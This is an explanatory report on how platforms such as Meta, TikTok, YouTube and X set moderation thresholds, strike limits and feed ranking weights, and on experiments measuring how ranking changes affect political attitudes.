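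Meta also treats some customers more leniently than others at the same level of suspicion. When its systems flag an advert from one of its 11 main Chinese agency partners, the advert stays up until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Horwitz tested this protection with adverts that promised a return of 10 per cent a week. In an early test without an agency, Meta's systems shut down the flagged adverts immediately. The adverts he placed through agency accounts ran for a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users. This was one reporter's small experiment, but the results match the policy in the documents.

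### How many strikes an account gets

Platforms also decide how many recorded violations, called strikes, an account can collect before they block it. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta would flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising.

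The best-known strike limit emerged in a US lawsuit that school districts brought against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that Meta had a "17x" policy for accounts engaged in the "trafficking of humans for sex". She said an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Meta suspended it at the 17th, a limit she called very high by industry standards. *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes her testimony and an internal document that the districts' lawyers say confirms it.

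Her two descriptions differ in meaning, because adults can sell sex without anyone trafficking them. The legal news service MLex reported that jurors in a separate case, brought by the state of New Mexico, saw a document with a 17-strike limit for prostitution and sexual solicitation. This report supports the number and suggests that the limit covered more than trafficking.

Meta contested both cases. New Mexico won a $942 million judgment, according to the state's own briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. The state's claims covered Meta's product design and public statements in general, so the judgment is not a ruling on the strike limit alone. In the school districts' litigation, the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* denied the companies' request to end one district's case without a trial. The order allows the claims to go to trial but does not decide whether they are true.

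Strike limits protect people from losing an account because of a platform's mistakes, but after the first few strikes, each additional one adds very little protection. If one strike in ten is mistaken and the mistakes are independent, the chance that three strikes are all mistaken is one in 1,000. The risk of error alone therefore cannot easily justify a limit of 17 strikes, unless the system repeatedly makes mistakes about the same account. High limits also do more harm when a platform misses many violations. If Meta caught half of an account's violations, the account would have committed an average of 34 violations by its 17th strike.

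A better argument for giving large advertisers more strikes is that they run more adverts. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest adverts, an honest company with 50,000 adverts will collect 500 mistaken strikes. But Meta could protect that company by setting the strike limit as a share of each advertiser's adverts instead of a number. A large advertiser whose adverts were mostly fraudulent would then reach the limit quickly.

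The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, has influenced the strike system. On its recommendation, Meta expanded a scheme that lets users erase a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the rules. According to Meta, over three months in the first half of 2025, 80 per cent of the Facebook users and 85 per cent of the Instagram users who started the course finished it. The scheme erased more than 2 million strikes. Nearly half of those who answered a question about their violation said they had not known the rule. Users who want a strike erased have a reason to say this, but if even some of them were telling the truth, the number of strikes is a poor measure of bad intent.

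The Board's work on automated enforcement has also led Meta to make more use of Dynamic Multi-Review, in which more than one reviewer checks a case, to reduce wrongful removals. The Board can recommend such changes but does not set the thresholds. Meta says it has committed to carrying out, or exploring the feasibility of, 81 per cent of the Board's 309 recommendations.

### Settings that Meta disclosed in court

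The school districts' lawsuit also revealed some thresholds. In sworn answers quoted in the *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*, Meta gave 0.94 as the score at which its classifiers automatically delete photos and videos that promote self-harm. Its classifiers for eating disorders had no deletion threshold because they did not delete anything automatically. The plaintiffs' lawyers write that the same was true of its classifiers for child sexual abuse material and for content that sexualises children.

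The lawyers take the 0.94 threshold to mean that Meta would not automatically remove a post even if it was 93.99 per cent certain that the post glorified self-harm. This is correct only if the scores are calibrated. A post below the threshold may still be removed, because the platform can send it to a moderator. The answers cover only classifiers, and platforms typically also use hash matching to find copies of known abuse images.

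The case also revealed why Meta had not automated more of its child safety enforcement. In 2021 its product managers noted that they could lower the precision required for automatic deletion or quarantine, but decided against it. They cited a high risk of false positives, the harsh penalties for child safety offences, and a lack of appeals staff to restore wrongly disabled accounts.

The lawyers point out that Meta could have hired more appeals staff, which would have made mistakes easier to reverse and a lower threshold less risky. Meta also had too few moderators to review what the classifiers flagged. In November 2020, its capacity to review child exploitation images was about 30 per cent of what it needed, according to an internal document the lawyers cite.

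Legal duties can push thresholds in the opposite direction. US companies report suspected child exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which passes tips to the police. One New Mexico agent testified that the number of tips his department received from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*, a summary of Guardian reporting. Many of the tips lacked essential images or text, or did not describe a crime, such as one about a conversation between girls about the cutest celebrities. Officers suspected that Meta's AI was flagging too much because the company wanted to avoid penalties under a law that had expanded what platforms must report. Meta disputes the criticism.

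Meta's own figures also show that its reports about inappropriate interactions with children rose from more than 281,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 528,000 in the second. More abuse, better detection or a lower threshold could each explain the rise, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. If the officers are right, Meta required little certainty to report a user to the authorities while it was requiring more certainty to remove a post.

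### Whose view prevails

In the cases that reached the public, product managers and integrity staff worked out the detailed settings, while executives and staff responsible for revenue limited how far they could go. In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the largest accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high", according to Reuters. The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the adverts, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

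Zuckerberg's own role is harder to establish. In the second half of 2024, a specialist team cut banned adverts' share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19 to 9 per cent. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

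Policy staff influence moderation differently, by deciding what the classifiers should look for. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its rules. The rest, including offers of 80 per cent off a designer brand and adverts for fake concert tickets, went against the spirit of the rules but not the wording. A lower threshold would not reliably catch such adverts if the classifier has learned to follow the wording.

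The clearest recorded disagreement between teams was over a product setting rather than a threshold. In August 2020 Meta considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the change, according to the *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting that it would reduce daily teenage users by 2.2 per cent over five years. Meta did not launch the change that year. In March 2021 it announced a weaker version, which preselected the private option for new users under 16. Jayakumar testified that it was generally difficult to make safety changes that might significantly affect growth or the number of daily users.

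When TikTok tested a safety feature that prompted minors to manage their screen time, it also checked whether the prompt reduced use of the app. An internal report listed "stay duration", the time users spent in the app, as a guardrail metric and recorded no statistically significant change. The lawyers' evidence does not prove their claim that TikTok accepted safety features only if they did not reduce engagement. In another test, stay duration did fall, and staff reported that the drop was "within guidance", so TikTok was willing to accept some loss. The size of the drop is blacked out in the public version of the brief.

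These examples probably exaggerate how often growth and revenue prevail. Lawyers and journalists look for decisions in which a company put money ahead of safety, and employees are more likely to leak a decision that angered them. When an integrity team changes a threshold and nobody objects, people have little reason to make the decision public.

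## Who decides what a feed is built to maximise?

People choose the weights in a feed's formula, just as they choose a classifier's threshold. Typically, executives choose a broad goal, data scientists turn it into a metric, and ranking engineers look for weights that raise the metric.

### How one weight can reorder a feed

The weighted sum that Instagram and other platforms use can also include a penalty for posts that are probably harmful:

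score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of each action) − penalty × predicted chance of harm

Suppose the neighbour's screenshot is competing with a friend's holiday photo for the top of a feed. A like has a weight of 1, and the penalty is 0.1.

| | Holiday photo | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Predicted chance of a comment | 1% | 6% |
| Hate speech score | 0.01 | 0.86 |
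| Total if a comment has a weight of 3 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| Total if a comment has a weight of 6 | 0.259 | 0.324 |

The order reverses once the comment weight passes 4.7. An engineer who raises the comment weight to encourage conversation can therefore cancel out the demotion of probable hate speech, even though the predictions and the penalty stay the same. The integrity team would then have to raise the penalty to about 0.18 to put the photo back on top.

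A platform can also demote a post by cutting its score by a percentage, but this has little effect if scores vary widely. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, the average Facebook post scored a few hundred points, while some scored a billion or more. A 90 per cent cut would still leave a billion-point post with 100 million points.

### From a goal to a launch

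Engineers usually try out a new weight with an A/B test. They show the existing feed to one random group of users and the changed feed to another, then check whether the change raised the target metric and whether it harmed any guardrail metrics. Managers then decide in a launch review whether everyone gets the change.

A team that wants to demote harmful posts has to pass the same review. Harmful posts can attract many comments and shares, so demoting them may lower engagement. If it does, the team has to convince the reviewers that the loss is worthwhile, or weaken the demotion until the loss is small enough. An engagement guardrail can therefore restrict moderation much as the revenue limit restricted Meta's enforcement against scams.

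Engagement is also easier to measure than harm. Suppose each group in a test has a million users, who open the app five times a day on average, with a standard deviation of five. The test can detect a change of about 0.3 per cent in that average. To measure harm, the company has people label 10,000 views from each group, and one view in a thousand normally shows a violation. It would expect ten violations in the group without the demotion. If the demotion halved that number to five, the difference could easily be chance. The reviewers would see a clear loss of engagement and an uncertain reduction in harm, even if the demotion worked very well. Using classifier scores instead of human labels would allow a much larger sample, but the measurement would include the classifier's mistakes.

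### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. That December the company drew up a plan to rank the feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced a new goal for product managers. Instead of concentrating on showing users relevant posts, they were to encourage more interaction between friends and relatives.

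He gave users' well-being as the reason, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than interaction, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The documents also show a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that staff feared users would eventually abandon Facebook if the decline continued. The two motives are compatible. An employee argued in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

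Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Comments earned the same points whether they were part of a friendly conversation or a quarrel. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed article about things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they earned as many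 points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier. Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

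Staff also warned about the effect on politics. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had raised its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have reason to blame Facebook for their tone, but the company's data scientists also concluded from their own work that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One called the problem "an increasing liability".

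An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed much of the effect the parties described. If a party writes angrier posts because of the new ranking, users in both test groups see them. The company can learn from the comparison how the ranking treats existing posts, but little about how publishers will respond once everyone has the new feed.

### The fix that had to protect engagement

Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

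The integrity team wanted to extend the change to all content. Limiting it to certain topics meant relying on a classifier to recognise them, and according to an internal Facebook launch plan, the classifier for civic content missed much of it in many countries the company considered at risk. Under the plan, staff would test how the extension affected misinformation and inflammatory posts, as well as "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (visits to the app).

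In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to apply the change more widely. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had begun as a measure of whether the feed was good for people, but it now limited which safety measures could launch, even though staff had found that pursuing it contributed to the problem.

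Zuckerberg did not reject every change that might reduce engagement. Facebook had already accepted the narrower version, and changes were under way in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of the feed, said the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

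### How much an angry face counted

The weight Facebook gave the angry emoji was long disputed. From 2017, Facebook counted each reaction emoji, including "angry", as worth five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Emojis counted for more because choosing one suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like did (Nieman Lab, 2021).

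In 2019 staff proposed reducing the weight, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 it cut the weight of reactions to one and a half times that of a like. By October 2021 an angry reaction had a weight of zero, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Cato defended the original weighting by noting that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight did far more overall to promote posts that people loved. That is a good reply to the claim that Facebook designed its formula to spread anger, but it doesn't answer the complaint about individual posts. Each "angry" reaction earned a post the same five points as a "love" reaction, so a publisher who was good at provoking anger could still benefit from it.

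### Does engagement show what users value?

Companies have a reasonable case for using engagement. Users don't have time to rate every post, but their clicks, comments and viewing time produce data about almost everything they see. Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted by Canal Meio, said the company had tested several versions of MSI and done significant research before launching it. He said the goal was still to improve people's experience, and that Facebook kept revising the formula in response to research and user feedback. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

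Different kinds of engagement can favour different posts. YouTube has changed its main measure twice for this reason, according to a 2021 company blog post by Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering. It first relied on clicks, which favoured misleadingly titled videos that people soon abandoned. In 2012 it began to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Views immediately fell by about 20 per cent, but YouTube kept the change.

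YouTube's leaders made watch time a company goal, aiming for a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, and the site reached that total in October. But people can spend a long time on videos they later regret watching, so YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

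A made-up example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose YouTube offers each of three videos to 1,000 people.

| | Misleading title | Endless drama | Repair tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Average minutes watched | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 400 | 240 |
| Share of minutes rated four or five stars | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Valued minutes | 10 | 160 | 216 |

Each video ranks first on a different measure. All three measures reflect something users did or said, so the goal of "giving people what they want" does not determine which one to use.

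Surveys also have weaknesses. The people who answer may differ from those who do not, and the company chooses the question and when to ask it. Predicted answers also depend partly on the same viewing habits that the survey was meant to correct for. But surveys can reveal problems that engagement metrics do not show, as they did at Facebook in 2018.

Reducing low-quality content does not always reduce engagement. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that result is typical, a short test may overstate how much a demotion reduces engagement, because users need time to discover that the feed has improved. But the company chose this one favourable result, and Facebook's managers clearly expected some demotions to reduce engagement.

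### What X published in 2023

X is the only major social network to have published much of the code behind its feed. It first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes some of the ranking weights included in the documentation. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to was worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* adds that negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested in this tweet", also had a high weight, which gave users some control over what they saw.

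These numbers soon went out of date. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* records a revision that cut the reply weight from 27 to 13.5. Musk, the company's owner, had promised to keep the published code current. Social Media Today overlooked this early revision when it wrote in 2026 that X had never updated the code.

The release also left out the data and the trained models. The word "weights" has two meanings here. Ranking weights are the few dozen numbers that people choose to set how much a reply or a like counts. Model weights are the far more numerous values that a model learns from data, and they determine its estimate of how likely a particular user is to reply. Without the model weights, an outsider could see that replies counted for a lot but could not calculate which posts would reach whom. Critics quoted in Robison's (2023)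 *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* objected that the code lacked the data needed to understand it.

### What X published in 2026

The January 2026 release revealed less about human choices than the 2023 one had. X now made its predictions with a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. It published the system's structure but withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It also withheld the training data and the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that these omissions made the feed impossible to reproduce.

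Lazzaroni also said that the 2023 system had counted a post's actual likes and replies, whereas the new one used predictions. But the 2023 documentation defined each term in the formula as a predicted probability. X changed how it made the predictions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that Grok's role in ranking posts was unclear.

In August 2026 X published the ranking weights after all, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, said outsiders could even run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists some of the weights:

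| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action. Rare actions therefore need large weights to have much effect. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link only 0.02. Many readers had wrongly taken the weights to mean that one copied link was worth 40 likes. The weight of −234 for reporting a post works the same way. The formula subtracts points for the chance that this viewer will report the post and does not count reports from other people, so one report does not cancel 468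 likes.

The reply weight fell from 27 in 2023 to 5 in 2026, but for the same reason, this does not prove that replies matter less. If the new model predicts higher chances of a reply, a smaller weight could have the same effect. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other.

X makes several more choices after computing the weighted sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. X also applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from followed accounts. Some use spam classifiers tuned for high recall, because X accepts more false alarms for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts the viewer chose to follow.

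By December 2026 X had changed some weights again. Mick, a user who analysed the latest code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72, while the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so anyone who followed the penalty alone would have misread the change.

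X has also written rules against posts that chase engagement, which its own weights may encourage. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) covers a study of the feed's reliance on posts that provoke anger. Under one of the new rules, a post that X labels as pushing people to reply gets no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because the switch that controls it is missing from the public code. Another rule, which X has built but left switched off, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern labelled "negativity" in X's code.

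## What happens when the ranking objective is changed?

A company can find out what a new ranking objective does by running an A/B test, but it rarely publishes the results. Academic researchers have run their own experiments, some with the company's help and some without. In these experiments, changing the objective usually changes what people see but has less effect on what they believe, and several of the largest experiments found no effect on beliefs.

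### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Researchers usually compare an engagement-based feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

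The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The political tweets it selected also left users feeling slightly worse about the other side.

For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred tweets from the engagement-based feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred political tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted on politics.

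Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking formula. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, led by the university's William Brady, with 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Its users saw less toxic content than those with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement-based feed to imitate a commercial one, so the percentages may not hold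 on X or Facebook.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. The algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also showed 20 per cent more conservative posts but only 3 per cent more liberal ones.

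*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Ranking lets a platform demote posts it distrusts, and sorting purely by time removes those demotions.

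### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a different feed, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the 20 or so they had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. This filtered out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

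The researchers could largely avoid this by changing how they broke ties. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many tweets with equal scores. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without political hostility greatly reduced the hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side. However, the researchers chose this tie-break without users having asked for it.

Nobody used this feed in daily life, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half the tweets available for it. A platform could choose from far more posts, perhaps including civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

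### Reordering a feed from the browser

Researchers can change a feed without the company's permission once it reaches the user's computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with a browser extension. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and the server returned the posts in a new order. The process added about three seconds the first time the feed loaded, and 74 per cent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

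The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 US users and lasted ten days, the first three without changes. For one group, the extension pushed down posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, cutting exposure to them by 91 per cent. Afterwards this group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than its control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the extension increased exposure by 23 per cent, and participants felt 2.5 degrees cooler.

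Both estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for the first runs from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell how long the change lasted. They found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method on Facebook, X and Reddit together, for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

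| Feed | What the extension did |
|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and similar content |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters |
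| Add news | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources |

Taken together, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Only the second and fifth feeds had a statistically significant effect individually. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so there was a fair chance that one would pass the usual 5 per cent standard by luck. The result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar one.

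Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and time on Reddit by 12. The increase suggests that X's existing feed did not maximise time spent, so some changes could reduce hostility without reducing use. A team defending a safety change in a launch review at X could point to that increase, while a team at Facebook would have to justify a small loss in time spent. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The experiment found no effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence.

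The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because politicians and publishers would adapt to it. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could change people's feeds without an extension. In summer 2023 they paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

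About a quarter of participants started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed none of these views. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the parties.

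The researchers think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it influences whom people follow. Among those who switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. After users turn the algorithm off, they still see posts from the accounts they follow. If this explanation is right, an experiment that turns an algorithm off will miss much of its influence.

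The two groups may also have differed from the start. Users had to opt in to the chronological feed, and those who did were older and more likely to have been to college. The researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as whether some users had a stronger wish to control what appears in their feed.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms do not change political attitudes comes from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave consenting users chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or demoted sources that shared the user's politics, also found no effect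 on polarisation.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports a further experiment from the project. For three months, the researchers removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70 per cent, with no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen the most of their posts.

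The change removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, according to the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Rizoiu also points out that a source counted as trustworthy if the fact-checkers had not caught it, so the experiment could not measure the effect of falsehoods they missed.

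*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), another paper from the project, explains that Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data, and that Meta wrote the code that first processed the platform's records. The outside academics reviewed that code and had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. But Meta could still change the ordinary feed, and did so while the experiments were running.

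### The emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranked feed, which it called "break glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes also affected the control group in the chronological-feed experiment, because that group still had the ranked feed.

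Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24 per cent after the election. If the emergency measures had cut the number of untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24 per cent, it would have contained about 78 without them, and ordinary ranking would have reduced such posts by 22 per cent instead of 41.

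This calculation is rough. The measures covered just part of the experiment, so the answer would fall between the two figures. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and other events after the election may have affected what people viewed.

The researchers had assigned users to the two feeds at random, so the difference between the groups was real. But for part of the study, they were testing an algorithm that Meta had altered for an emergency, while many readers took the study as a test of Facebook's normal algorithm. If the emergency feed was calmer than usual, a comparison with the normal feed might have shown an effect on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues measured news viewing, not attitudes, so their letter cannot settle this.

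*Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The researchers stood by their work. They had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Critics replied in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the project's original papers had explicitly mentioned the measures.

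Outsiders know little about what most of the measures did or when they applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. Facebook withdrew several around the start of December, while the experiment was still running. The control group's feed therefore probably changed at least twice, and readers of the original paper had no way of knowing this.

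### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who changed the feed | Length of change | Attitudes or perceptions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Researchers, through an extension | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Researchers, through an extension | 6 months | Feelings towards both parties, slightly |
| Northwestern University | Researchers, with their own feeds | 8 weeks | Perceptions of how hostile other users were |
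| Gauthier and colleagues | Users, with X's own setting | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events, only when switching the algorithm on |
| Guess and colleagues | Meta | 3 months | None detected |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Meta | 3 months | None detected |

The size of the change to the feed probably matters more than the length of the experiment. The shortest experiment found an effect, while two much longer ones did not. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues pushed down had made up about 11 per cent of participants' feeds, while Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed only about 1 per cent of what Facebook users saw. Piccardi's team also recruited only people who already saw a fair amount of politics on X, so their result may not apply to users who see little of it.

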